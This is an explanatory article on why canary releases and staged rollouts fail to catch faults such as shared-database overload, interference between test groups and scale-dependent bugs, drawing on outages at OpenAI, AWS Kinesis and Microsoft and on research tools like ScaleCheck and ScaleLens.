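Faults that affect each request independently appear in proportion to traffic. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests per second and a new version fails one request in 10,000. The canary receives 100 requests per second, so it fails 36 in an hour. After a full release, the service would fail 3,600 an hour, the same fraction of a hundred times as many requests.

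If the canary fails no requests, operators can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each request fails with probability p, the chance that n requests in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n requests without a failure, operators can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After an hour without failures in the example, or 360,000 requests, that limit is about 1 in 120,000. After the 100 calls that AWS may require for a particular function, it is still about 3%.

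This calculation treats every request as an equally good test, but *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) reports that some faults become visible only after hours of cumulative traffic. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same as more machines receive the change, which is often untrue when the machines share a resource.

Suppose the servers share a database that runs at 85% of its capacity. The new version saves a record of each request after sending the answer, which adds 20% to the request's database work. When a share f of the servers run the new version, the database load is 0.85 × (1 + 0.2f) of capacity. In a canary release to 1% of the servers, the load is 85.17%, an increase too small to notice amid normal traffic variation. At full release it is 102%, and the queue grows until requests time out. The database reaches its limit only when 88% of the servers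 have changed, so most of the staged rollout can go well too. If clients retry, the service becomes vulnerable to a metastable failure at a load below that limit.

Other faults occur only when two changed machines communicate. For example, if a new version compresses messages only when both sender and receiver support it, a compression fault can appear only between two changed machines. If machines contact each other at random, the chance that both are changed is f × f, or one in 10,000 exchanges when f is 1%. A fault that would spoil 1,000 messages an hour after full release then spoils one every ten hours during the canary release. If the fault needed only one changed machine, it would spoil ten an hour. If three changed machines have to be involved, the share falls to one in a million. AWS begins with a single machine, so a fault that needs two or more changed machines cannot occur at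 that step.

A canary can also miss a metastable failure because it ends before a trigger occurs. If a service meets four large enough triggers a year, a 24-hour stage has about a 1.1% chance (4 in 365) of including one. The operators would have to wait nine months for a 95% chance of meeting at least one. Even then, they would learn little if only 1% of the machines had changed, because the other 99% would respond to the trigger as they always had.

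Uber creates one rare trigger deliberately instead of waiting for it. A new version of an important service must keep working in Uber's canary zone while the company blocks traffic to less important services for five minutes. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) reports that in 45 days this test covered about 8,000 deployments a week and found three faulty ones, or roughly one in 17,000. The test covers only the trigger that Uber chose. It can find services that wrongly depend on less important ones, because that fault shows up in a small deployment, but it does not put the load of a fully changed fleet on a shared database.

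### Why both groups slow down together

In the database example, servers running the old and new versions send queries to the same database, where the queries wait in the same queue. The new version saves its extra record only after answering, so its users wait no longer than users of the old version.

The table shows how this develops as the rollout widens. It uses a standard, simple queueing model in which the time per query is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of the database's capacity in use.

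| Servers changed | Load on the database | Time per query, compared with before the release | Difference between changed and unchanged servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85.17% | 1.01 times | None |
| 10% | 86.7% | 1.13 times | None |
| 50% | 93.5% | 2.3 times | None |
| 80% | 98.6% | 10.7 times | None |
| 100% | 102% | Grows without limit | No unchanged servers remain |

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) explains that Google's canary analysis is meant to answer the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?", not whether the service is healthy. Here the answer is no at every stage, even when each query takes ten times as long as before. A fixed latency limit would stop the rollout partway through, but at 1% the rise in latency is too small to exceed any sensible limit. If users had to wait for the extra record to be saved, the canary would look slower, but only by the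 time needed to save one record. That difference would still not include the delay that the record causes for everyone else.

A shared cache can hide a change's effect in the same way. *Leaky Abstraction In Online Experimentation Platforms* (2017) considers a new version that stores some data for each user in a shared cache. The cache may have room for half the users' data but, with all of it, may have to discard entries that are still needed. An experiment on 50% of the traffic then mispredicts how the version behaves at 100%. The paper recommends repeating the experiment at 90% and watching how often the cache discards entries.

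Load balancers also let canary servers affect the unchanged ones. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023) simulates a pool of servers in which each new job goes to the server with the shortest queue. When the researchers doubled the speed of some servers, they cleared their queues sooner and received more jobs, which left less work for the others. The load on the unchanged servers was therefore no longer a reliable measure of how busy the pool would have been without the change.

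### The effect of changing everything

Statisticians, who call the change a treatment, have a precise way to describe this problem. Let N(f) be the average result for units with the new version when a share f of all units has it, and O(f) the average result for units that still have the old version. Three quantities then matter:

- The measured effect is N(f) − O(f), the difference between the two groups during the experiment.
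- The spillover is O(f) − O(0), the change that the treatment causes in units that did not receive it.
- The total effect is N(1) − O(0), the difference between changing everything and changing nothing.

Operators want to know the total effect, but a canary gives only the measured effect. The two are equal if no unit affects another. With interference, they can differ by any amount. In the database example, the measured effect on latency is zero at every share, while the total effect is an outage.

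In one case at Netflix, the effect measured in a partial test had the opposite sign to the effect of full deployment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Netflix capped the data rate of its videos, which cut its traffic in many countries by 25% and relieved congested networks. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan et al., 2021) describes a test of the cap on part of the traffic in a very congested network. Throughput, the rate at which data arrives, was 5% lower for the capped videos than for the others, so the cap appeared to make congestion slightly worse.

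To find out why, the researchers used two similar links between Netflix and an internet provider, both of which became congested every evening. They capped 95% of the viewing sessions on one link and 5% on the other, for five days and about 14 million sessions. On each link, capped sessions again had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones. But capped sessions on the mostly capped link had 12% higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the mostly uncapped link. The few uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link gained the most, 16%, because they used the capacity that the capped sessions had freed.

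The 12% is an approximation because the researchers compared 95% with 5%, not 100% with 0%. The links also differed somewhat before the experiment, though not measurably in throughput. Few companies could repeat the test, since even Netflix, with thousands of such links, had only these two that were suitable.

The result also shows that a larger canary does not fix the comparison, because the test at 95% was as wrong as the test at 5%. Spang and colleagues found the same in a laboratory test with ten applications sharing one link. Applications that opened two connections got twice the throughput of those that opened one, whatever the mix, so an operator rolling out the change in stages would have approved it at every stage before the last. When all ten opened two, none gained any throughput, and the share of data they had to resend tripled.

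Interference can also make a good change look bad. Another laboratory test examined pacing, in which a computer sends data at even intervals instead of in bursts. Whenever only some connections used pacing, they had half the throughput of the others. When all connections used it, throughput was the same as without pacing, and far less data had to be resent.

### Measured cases at eBay and Airbnb

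Much of the evidence on interference comes from online marketplaces, because their buyers compete for goods and their sellers compete for buyers. In 2014, Blake and Coey studied an experiment in which eBay sent marketing emails to only some customers. Holtz and Aral (2020) recount in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* that simply comparing the two groups overstated the emails' effect by about a factor of two.

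An auction has only one winner, so if an email persuades a customer to bid and win, another bidder loses. That bidder may be in the group that received no emails, in which case the comparison counts the same item twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other, even though eBay has sold no more than before.

Blake and Coey therefore compared auctions instead of customers, and used only auctions in which most bidders came from the same group. This removes most of the competition between groups within each auction. Some interference remains because bidders also move between auctions, so the factor of two is not exact either.

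The most careful measurement comes from an experiment that Airbnb ran from 16 to 21 March 2019. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which tested a change in guest fees using two methods of random assignment at once. The researchers first grouped 2.6 million listings into clusters of at most 1,000, putting together listings that people tended to view in the same search. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned each listing at random to a higher or a lower fee. In the other three quarters, they randomized by cluster, giving all the listings in a cluster the same kind of fee.

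With listings assigned one by one, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. With whole clusters assigned together, the estimated reduction was 0.277. About 20% of the first estimate was therefore due to interference, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Guests who saw both kinds of listing probably chose the cheaper ones, which was harder to do when similar listings all had the same fee. The true bias is probably larger than 20%, because guests can still compare listings from different clusters.

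The researchers expected more interference where guests were few and could choose among many empty rooms. They estimated 29% there and 12% where rooms were scarce, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the study, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), also covers a second pricing experiment, which shows how hard the bias is to detect. Even with millions of listings, the estimates have wide margins of error.

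A simple model used by Holtz and colleagues explains why these experiments overstated an effect and why a canary on a shared database misses one. In the model, a unit's result changes by β if the unit is treated, and by γ times the share of its neighbours or competitors that are treated. Comparing individually assigned units measures β, but the total effect is β + γ. At Airbnb, β was −0.345 bookings and γ was at least +0.068, because each listing lost guests when its own fee rose and gained some when its competitors' fees rose. With the shared database, β is zero and all the harm is in γ. With Netflix's cap, β was negative and γ was positive and larger.

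In this model the error does not depend on f. Airbnb's experiment treated half the listings and was still wrong by a fifth. With a small canary, γf, the part of the harm that has already occurred, is also tiny, so operators who look at the whole service instead of comparing groups will find little wrong either.

### Assigning whole clusters or whole periods

The most direct way to avoid the error is to observe the service with the change applied everywhere. *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators Under Interference* (2026) recommends a version of this for experiments on users: estimate the result under full treatment directly, where there is no interference, and use assumptions only to bound the result without treatment. This doesn't suit a canary, because operators already know how the old version behaves across the whole fleet and run the canary to learn how the new one behaves before they deploy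 it everywhere.

Assigning whole clusters is a compromise. Holtz and colleagues prove that in their model it never increases the bias, provided that the treatment affects all treated units in one direction and all their competitors in one direction. Cluster assignment removes more of the bias when the clusters affect each other less.

For a web service, a good cluster is a group of machines with its own database and cache. AWS's waves come close to this. Once the first region runs only the new version, a database that serves only that region carries the whole extra load, which would never happen with one changed machine. But AWS starts with a region that gets few requests, so the database may be far from its limit. A resource that all regions share would still carry only a small part of the extra load.

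Clusters also make the estimate less precise, because there are fewer clusters than individual units and they differ more from each other. In simulations with 8,855 Airbnb listings around Miami, Holtz and Aral found that clusters reduced the bias by up to 62% but could increase the estimate's overall error by up to 75%.

Wang's *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace* describes an eBay test of price advice for sellers. The test assigned about 10,000 product categories instead of individual sellers, because buyers switch between sellers of the same phone but rarely from phones to shoes. One category, DVDs and Blu-ray discs, sold nearly twice as many items as the next largest, so the group that happened to include it looked more successful whether or not the advice worked. Taking earlier sales into account reduced this noise more than tenfold. A cloud provider with a few dozen regions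 would have far fewer units to assign than eBay's 10,000 categories.

A company can also run a switchback experiment, which alternates at random between treating everyone and treating no one. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that a company whose drivers compete for passengers can treat a whole city as one unit, since comparing two groups of drivers in the same city would give a biased answer. Spang and colleagues used their Netflix data to emulate a switchback between whole days, and its estimates of the total effect were close to those from the two links. A single switch from old to new did worse because it compared weekdays with a weekend. For the same reason, Google warns operators against judging a canary by a before-and-after comparison.

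City-wide events such as storms also reduce precision, and adding users in each city does not help. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows that unequal city sizes multiply the variance from these events by 1 + v², where v is the standard deviation of city sizes divided by their mean. The variance doubles when the standard deviation equals the mean.

Another difficulty is carryover, in which one period affects the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that because of carryover, a standard switchback may need eight times as many periods to halve its error. Discarding the data from just after each switch reduces this to a little more than four times as many. Both results assume that the effects of a period fade.

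A switchback test alternates every server between the old and new versions, but in a metastable failure the effects of one period do not fade in the next. If the new version pushes the database into lasting overload, the database stays overloaded when every server runs the old version again. The comparison between periods then shows little difference, just as a comparison between servers does. A switchback also exposes everyone to the change, so a company can use it to measure a change it already believes to be safe, but not to find out whether an unknown one will cause an outage.

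### Can operators extrapolate from the cost of a request?

Operators could reply that they can measure how much database work each request causes on the canary and calculate the total for the whole fleet, so they do not need to wait for the database to slow down.

This works well in the database example. The total load rises by only 0.17 percentage points, but the work per request on the canary rises by 20%, which is easy to detect. A full rollout would therefore raise the database load from 85% to 102% of capacity (85% × 1.2), so the operators know that they must stop the rollout or enlarge the database.

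Operators can do this only if they know which servers caused which work. *FIRE* (2026), which covers tests that send an unreleased program's calls to real services, finds that operators can attribute errors most reliably at the first service a program calls. To attribute errors in later services, they need the caller's identity to be passed along with the request. They must also measure the right thing. Google suggests judging a canary by no more than about a dozen measurements, and prefers errors and latency to processor use because a program can use more processor time without harming anyone. This avoids false alarms, but a team that follows it may leave out the measure of resource use on which the forecast depends.

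The forecast must also extrapolate the extra work the change causes, not symptoms such as latency. Extra work grows in proportion to the number of changed servers, but latency does not. In the example, the database cannot keep up at full release, yet changing 1% of the fleet raises the time per query by only about 1.1%. Multiplying that increase by 100 would predict that queries take a little more than twice as long at full release, which many services could tolerate.

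*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows when the early stages of a rollout can predict the result of a full release. If a fraction f of units is treated at random, an effect that needs k particular units to be treated together occurs with probability fᵏ. If no effect needs more than d units, the average result is a polynomial in f of degree at most d. Measurements at enough different values of f determine the polynomial, and its value at f = 1 is the result of a full release. The operators do not need to know which units affect each other.

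If every effect needs only one changed unit, operators can calculate the total effect by measuring once before the release and once at share f, then dividing the difference by f. At 1%, this division also multiplies any error in the difference by 100. If the operators can measure the change in the database's total load only to within 0.1 percentage points, their forecast of 102% could be wrong by 10 points in either direction.

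Estimating effects that depend on pairs of units requires a third measurement. With measurements at 0%, 10% and 20%, the total effect is 45 times the result at 20%, minus 80 times the result at 10%, plus 35 times the result at 0%. This calculation multiplies random measurement error by about 100, or by about 12,000 if the stages are 0%, 1% and 2%. The method can therefore work late in a rollout, or with very precise measurements, but a small first stage provides almost no information about effects between pairs.

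Cortez and colleagues add that their assumption generally rules out thresholds and saturation, where the result depends on the total number of units changed. An overload is one such case, and a curve fitted to the early stages cannot show when the database will run out of capacity, so the operators have to learn that limit another way. *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (2025) follows how results develop over time instead of fitting a curve to the shares, but it also assumes that interference works the same way at every share. In one of its tests, the method overestimated the treatment's effect when that effect was weak and the results were already changing strongly for other reasons. A 1% canary on a busy service gives a similarly weak signal.

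Small tests can predict the results of a full launch if their designers know how the units affect each other. *A Counterfactual Framework for Seller Side AB Testing on Marketplaces* reports a Facebook test that boosted some sellers in the rankings and was designed to keep them from taking sales from the others. Halfway through, Facebook extended the boost to the remaining 98% of sellers, and the results stayed consistent. The designers had recognized in advance that sellers would affect each other by competing for buyers.

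Operators often lack that knowledge. Facebook's engineers took more than two years to discover that their cache servers were gathering connections on one network cable, so until then they could not have known what to measure. Even when operators know what to measure, the value can change once a service is in trouble. Suppose a new version adds a single retry, and one request in 1,000 fails on a normal day. The retry adds about 0.1% to the canary's load, and scaling that up to the whole fleet still gives an increase of 0.1%. But if a trigger makes every request fail, the same retry doubles the load.

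## Which faults appear only above a certain fleet size?

A canary changes only a small share of the fleet. Operators can avoid that limit by changing every machine in a separate test system, but that system is usually much smaller than the live fleet, and some faults depend on the number of machines rather than the share that has changed. A change that would take down a service on 5,000 machines may cause no fault in a test on 50.

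### Costs that grow faster than the fleet

Many kinds of overhead grow in proportion to the fleet, so they are easy to plan for. Others grow faster because each server communicates with every other server. If each of n servers keeps a link to all the others, each has n − 1 links and the whole fleet has n(n − 1). Ten servers have 90 links, while 1,000 servers have 999,000.

A similar problem arises when every machine regularly requests a list of everything in the system from a shared server. If the number of machines doubles, the server receives twice as many requests and each list is twice as long, so its work quadruples. Suppose 50 test machines use 0.1% of the server's capacity, too little to notice. Running the same software on 1,600 machines would require 102% of its capacity (0.1% × 32²), whereas a forecast based on load growing in proportion to the number of machines would be 3.2%.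 Quadrupling the server's capacity only doubles the number of machines it can support.

OpenAI ran into this kind of growth in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on a cluster, which is a group of machines, called nodes, managed together. Every node was watching a list of all the nodes, so Kubernetes had to send an update to every node whenever one joined or left. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), this traffic grew with the square of the number of nodes and occasionally reached a gigabyte per second. A new Kubernetes feature reduced it a thousandfold.

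Even resource use that grows in proportion to the cluster can cause a sudden failure if it reaches a fixed limit. The engineering blog ahmet.im describes a Kubernetes add-on upgrade that went fairly smoothly on test clusters and caused trouble only on larger live ones. The new version stored about 140 kilobytes per node, or 7 megabytes for 50 nodes and 700 megabytes for 5,000. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes a cluster of more than 1,000 nodes whose Kubernetes database reached its default two-gigabyte limit and stopped accepting changes. Every node then failed its health check, and in response the program that adjusts the cluster's size tried to shut down all the working machines.

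### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video service Sora were down or badly degraded for up to four hours and 22 minutes on 11 December 2024. A new monitoring service that OpenAI had introduced to make its systems more reliable caused the failure.

Kubernetes divides a cluster into a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which runs the programs that serve users. Requests to inspect or change the cluster go to the API servers in the control plane. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the monitoring service made every node send the API servers requests that took more resources to process in larger clusters. When thousands of nodes did this at once, they overwhelmed the control plane in most of OpenAI's large clusters.

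OpenAI does not name the operations, but *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) describes a common problem with such services. Mauskop works at the hosting company Render, where a monitoring service overwhelmed several control planes in May 2024. A monitoring program typically requests a list of the programs running on its own node. The Kubernetes database does not index programs by node, so a request that bypasses the API server's cache reads the records of the whole cluster and discards most of them. With 1,000 nodes running 20 programs each, one request reads 20,000 records to find 20. If every node sends one request, the total is 20 million records, compared with 50,000 in a cluster of 50 nodes.

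OpenAI gives the following timeline, in Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December | Engineers install the service on a test cluster and see no problems |
| 11 December, 2:23 p.m. | Engineers approve the change and the release process starts |
| 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alarms alert the engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Users begin to have minor problems, and engineers identify the cause |
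| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers begin moving traffic away from the failing clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on users reaches its peak |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last clusters recover |

Before the release, the engineers checked processor and memory use in all clusters, not just the test cluster, to make sure the new service would leave enough for other programs. But they did not assess the load on the API servers, where the damage occurred.

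Cached name lookups then hid the damage. Programs in the clusters find one another through DNS, which translates names into network addresses, and at OpenAI DNS depended on the control plane. Each node kept copies of recent answers, so programs could still reach one another after the control plane failed. These copies expired over the next 20 minutes. The whole rollout took only 29 minutes and finished four minutes after the engineers had identified the cause. Once the copies had expired, the nodes sent many more lookups to the DNS servers, which added to the load on the control plane.

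The engineers knew they had to remove the monitoring service, but the command to remove it also had to go through the overloaded API servers. To regain access, they shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the API servers, and gave those servers more resources, all at the same time. Together, these steps eventually let them remove the service. Some clusters then needed further repairs because many programs were downloading what they needed at once.

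Most of this was ordinary overload rather than a metastable failure, because the monitoring service was still running. But the overload lasted longer because it blocked the command that would have ended it. Kubernetes has a feature that can give administrators' requests priority over those of monitoring programs, but according to ahmet.im, it is unclear whether OpenAI used it or whether it would have been enough.

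Mauskop disputes one detail of OpenAI's explanation. DNS servers in Kubernetes need the API servers when they start, but once running they can answer from memory. Render learned this during a control-plane failure in January 2022, when its engineers restarted the machines hosting its DNS servers and the DNS servers could not start again. Mauskop suspects something similar happened at OpenAI. Render later moved its DNS servers out of the control plane, and its running services stayed up through the failures of May 2024.

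OpenAI promised five changes:

- It would release all infrastructure changes in stages and monitor the control plane as well as the programs that serve users.
- It would test whether the data plane can run without the control plane, and release faulty changes on purpose to check that its systems detect and reverse them.
- It would give engineers emergency access to the API servers.
- It would make the data plane less dependent on the control plane.
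- It would make clusters start faster, with better caching and limits on the rate of downloads, and practise replacing a whole cluster.

A staged rollout could have caught this fault, because each cluster has its own control plane. But an early stage would have had to include a large cluster, and engineers would have had to either wait longer than the 20 minutes during which the caches hid the damage or monitor the API servers directly. A post on ahmet.im describes waiting 30 to 60 minutes between batches of clusters. Starting with the smallest clusters is safer for users but would have delayed finding this fault. A canary on a few nodes of a large cluster could also have caught it if engineers had measured how much work each request created for the API servers. In the earlier example, each request from one of the 1,600 machines would create 32 times as much work as in the test system.

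OpenAI had encountered almost the same fault years earlier. It reported in 2018 that a research cluster slowed down after passing about 1,000 nodes because two monitoring programs were querying the API servers from every node. By 2021, the team that ran the research clusters tried to keep programs that run on every node from contacting the API servers. OpenAI's account of the 2024 outage does not mention the earlier slowdown or this practice.

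The size at which such a fault appears also changes as engineers redesign the software. Google Cloud has run a Kubernetes cluster of 130,000 nodes, in part by having the API servers answer list requests from memory and by replacing the database.

### The Kinesis outage: more servers, no new code

On 25 November 2020, Amazon Kinesis failed after engineers added servers to its front end. Kinesis processes data streams, such as logs, for customers and other AWS services. The front end, a fleet of many thousands of servers, checks each request and passes it to the right group of back-end servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) names this "relatively small addition of capacity" as the trigger and mentions no new software.

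Each front-end server kept a map showing which back-end group handled which data. It maintained the map by exchanging messages with every other front-end server, using a separate thread for each. A thread is a line of work within a program, and the operating system limits how many can exist at once. If the limit is 10,000 threads and each server needs 500 for other work, a fleet of 9,501 servers works normally, with every server exactly at the limit. Adding one more server pushes all 9,502 over it.

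This happened at Kinesis, though AWS does not publish the limit. The servers could no longer complete their maps, so they could not route requests. Redundancy did not help, because every server had the same number of links. Comparing old and new servers would not have revealed the cause either, because both failed.

The engineers added the servers between 2:44 and 3:47 a.m. Existing servers took up to an hour to discover the new ones, and the first alarms came at 5:15. The engineers suspected the new servers and began removing them as a precaution, but they also saw errors that seemed unrelated to them. For a while they thought a shortage of memory was the most likely cause. They confirmed the real cause at 9:39, more than four hours after the first alarms.

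By then the extra servers were gone, but the engineers still had to restart the whole front end. They could bring back only a few hundred servers per hour, because building the map used the same resources as answering requests. If they had gone faster, the new servers would have responded slowly, and Kinesis might have classified them as unhealthy and removed them again. The service returned to normal at 10:23 p.m., over 12 hours after the trigger ended. AWS does not describe a feedback loop that kept the servers broken, so the long recovery alone does not make this a metastable failure.

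The outage also affected customers such as Flickr, iRobot and Roku, Data Center Dynamics reported. AWS could not update its public status page in the usual way because the update tool needed a login service that depended on Kinesis.

Adding servers more slowly can prevent some failures of this kind. AWS's *Kubernetes Control Plane* advises customers not to enlarge a cluster by 10% or more at once, because the control plane needs time to grow with it. But the addition at Kinesis was small and took an hour, and adding the servers more slowly would have reached the same limit. An alarm on the number of threads could have warned the engineers, and AWS began adding such alarms afterwards. It also moved to fewer, larger servers, which reduced the number of threads each one needed.

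AWS's longer-term solution was to finish dividing the front end into cells, separate groups that each serve part of the traffic. The service can then grow by adding cells, while each cell stays within a tested size. The back end was already divided into cells.

But other things can still grow when the number of servers is limited. On 30 July 2024, one Kinesis cell that served only other AWS services had problems for almost seven hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* traces the problems to an unusually large number of shards, the units into which Kinesis divides a data stream. Most of these shards carried very little data.

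During a routine deployment, a management program moved shards away from each server due for an update. It balanced the servers mainly by the amount of data they carried, so a few received huge numbers of nearly idle shards. Every server regularly sent a status report on each of its shards, and the reports from these few servers became so large that they delayed reports from the others. The management program then treated healthy servers as failed and moved their shards too, which eventually overloaded another component.

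AWS had tested the management program extensively, and it had worked in many cells for months. Taking servers in and out of service was enough to start the trouble, even though the software being deployed was harmless. The other cells kept working normally, so the division into cells limited the damage.

### Bugs that a 100-node test misses

Scalability bugs are program errors that cause no symptoms until the system is large. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) examines 38 of them in seven systems that store or process data on many machines. Developers took a month on average to fix one, and five months at most. Few developers had access to a large enough cluster, and a test on 1,000 nodes could cost thousands of dollars per hour.

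Several of the bugs were in Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many nodes. The nodes regularly exchange updates on which nodes are working, and a node that receives no new update about another for too long marks that node as dead. When a node joined or left, the others had to recalculate which nodes held which data. In one version, this work grew roughly with the cube of the number of nodes, so four times as many nodes meant at least 64 times as much work.

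In a large cluster, this calculation delayed updates about which nodes were alive, and nodes began to mark working nodes as dead and then as alive again. This flapping, as the developers call it, can make data unreachable. A customer could expand a cluster from 50 nodes to 100 without trouble, but expanding from 200 to 400 made it unstable. In the researchers' tests, two of the bugs caused visible flapping with 256 nodes but not with 128.

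The problem returned several times as Cassandra changed. Developers made the calculation faster, but soon divided each node's data into as many as 256 parts, which multiplied the work again. They redesigned the calculation, and about a year later another change let it block the news for long periods. After they fixed that, flapping appeared when a customer started a cluster of more than 500 nodes from scratch, because starting from scratch used a different part of the code. A successful test at full size is therefore weak evidence that later versions, or operations the test did not include, will work at that size.

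Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues explain why extrapolation and simulation miss these bugs. A small cluster shows no symptoms to extrapolate from. A simulation tests a model of the program, which may leave out the detail that causes the bug. Cassandra's gossip protocol was scalable in theory, but the theory ignored the time that nodes needed to process the messages.

### Imitating hundreds of nodes on one machine

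*ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to run the real program at large scale on one ordinary 16-core computer. It also extended the collection to 55 bugs, all from clusters of 100 to 1,900 nodes. In 52 of them, the cause was code that repeats once for each item in a list that grows with the system. Forty were in maintenance operations, such as adding or removing nodes, which run less often than the code that serves users.

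ScaleCheck first looks for such loops by enlarging a cluster step by step to about 30 nodes, recording which lists grow, and finding the loops that iterate over them. A small cluster is enough because the lists visibly grow well before any symptoms appear. ScaleCheck found 131 loops in Cassandra and 92 in HDFS, a widely used file system for large clusters. Developers then write tests that use these loops.

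The next step is to run hundreds of nodes on one computer. Starting a separate copy of Cassandra for each node worked only up to about 50 nodes, after which the copies delayed one another too much. Letting all the nodes share one process and a small set of threads raised the limit to about 130. The researchers then recorded the result and duration of each slow calculation in an initial run. In later runs, the program waited that long and then used the recorded result, which left the processor free for other nodes. With this method they reached 512 nodes.

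The waiting also made the results more accurate. For one bug, a real cluster of 256 nodes had about 2,000 flaps. Without waiting, the imitation had 21,000 because its nodes were competing for the processor. With waiting, its count was close to the real one.

In tests on Cassandra, HDFS, Riak and Voldemort, ScaleCheck reproduced ten known bugs and found four new ones, one in Cassandra and three in HDFS. The new Cassandra bug appeared only at 512 nodes, where removing a single node caused almost 100,000 flaps. Cassandra's developers suggested waiting two minutes between changes, so adding 100 nodes would take more than three hours. One of the HDFS bugs could make the central server unresponsive for more than 40 seconds, and developers had already spent four weeks looking for it.

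ScaleCheck requires developers to modify the program under test and write the tests by hand, and the researchers had covered only 44% of the loops in Cassandra and 69% of those in HDFS. It targets processing time that grows with the number of nodes, not problems caused by more data or more requests. Its limit of 512 nodes is also far below the many thousands of servers in the Kinesis front end. Even at that size, ScaleCheck would probably have missed the Kinesis fault, because it replaces each node's own threads with shared ones, and the fault occurred when those separate threads exceeded the thread limit.

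### A larger study in 2026

Members of the same group later took part in a much larger study, *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues, 2026), which identified 444 scalability faults in more than 199,000 problem reports from ten systems. Only 98 of the faults, or 22%, depended on cluster size. Another 176 appeared as the data grew, 154 as the load grew, and 16 when many components failed at once. In 21 cases, the program used up an operating-system resource such as threads or network connections, as Kinesis did.

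The 444 faults are about one in 450 of the reports, which suggests that most faults do not need a large system to appear. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five systems and found that almost all could be reproduced with three nodes or fewer. Small tests are therefore worthwhile, but counting reports understates the importance of the remaining faults, because one fault in a very large cluster can affect millions of users.

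Zhu and colleagues also built ScaleLens, a tool that looks for these faults without imitating a large cluster. It runs the program on one machine while increasing some quantity, such as the number of nodes, tables or files, and counts how often each piece of code repeats. It then checks whether the code that repeats more as the quantity grows also does something risky, such as making other work wait, contacting another system, or using more and more memory.

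In a test on 55 known faults, a different set from the 55 in the ScaleCheck study, ScaleLens correctly identified 36. It found the responsible code in 38 cases, compared with nine for ScaleCheck's loop finder. The 17 it missed all involved several threads working at once. The test included only the types of fault that ScaleLens is designed to find, so its success rate over all scalability faults would be lower.

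ScaleLens also flagged 334 pieces of code in recent versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database Ignite. The researchers judged 35 of them necessary and the rest problems worth reporting. They had reported 27 so far, and developers had confirmed five of those and were investigating four.

Unlike ScaleCheck, ScaleLens does not reproduce the failure, so developers learn which code will use more resources but not at what size the system will fail. They must also choose which quantities to increase. A test that increased the number of servers and the amount of data, but not the number of nearly idle shards, would have missed the Kinesis problem of July 2024.

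## How can a change pass every stage and fail months later?

Even running a change on every live server can fail to reveal a fault if the conditions that expose it are rare. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a change on the servers that carry connections to Exchange Online, its email service. The staged rollout reached every region over several weeks, and the change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November it froze most of those servers, and people around the world lost their email for most of a day.

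The change was a Windows fix that Microsoft had prepared only for these servers, which it calls its networking gateway. Microsoft (2026) confirms in its final report of 20 November that the standard version of Windows did not contain the defect, so no other Windows user could have encountered it first.

### Why more cores made the fault worse

*Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who publicly explained the outage, blamed lock contention. A lock lets only one thread in a program use certain shared data at a time. A processor has several cores that can each run a thread, and while one core holds the lock, any other core that needs it has to wait.

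Some invented figures show why the number of cores matters. Suppose each request takes one millisecond of processor time, including 20 microseconds under the lock. A server with 16 cores can handle 16,000 requests per second, and at that rate the lock is in use 32% of the time. A server with 64 cores has enough processor time for 64,000 requests per second, but the lock limits it to 50,000.

Contention can also slow the lock itself, because waiting cores keep checking whether it is free, which delays the core that holds it. Suppose this doubles the time each request holds the lock to 40 microseconds. The lock can then pass only 25,000 requests per second. A 64-core server that normally handles 30,000 requests per second will fall behind once a short burst crowds the lock, and it will stay behind after the burst ends. The 16-core server can't get into this state, because its cores never send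 more than 16,000 requests per second to the lock, which can pass 25,000 even at its slowest.

Microsoft ran its load tests on servers with fewer cores than many in the live fleet. The mix of traffic was also different, according to Spiker (2026) in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. If the defect worked as in the example, engineers could have run those tests at full load for a year without finding it. The staged rollout reached the larger servers, but they presumably never carried enough load to cause heavy contention for the lock.

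### Three ordinary conditions on one day

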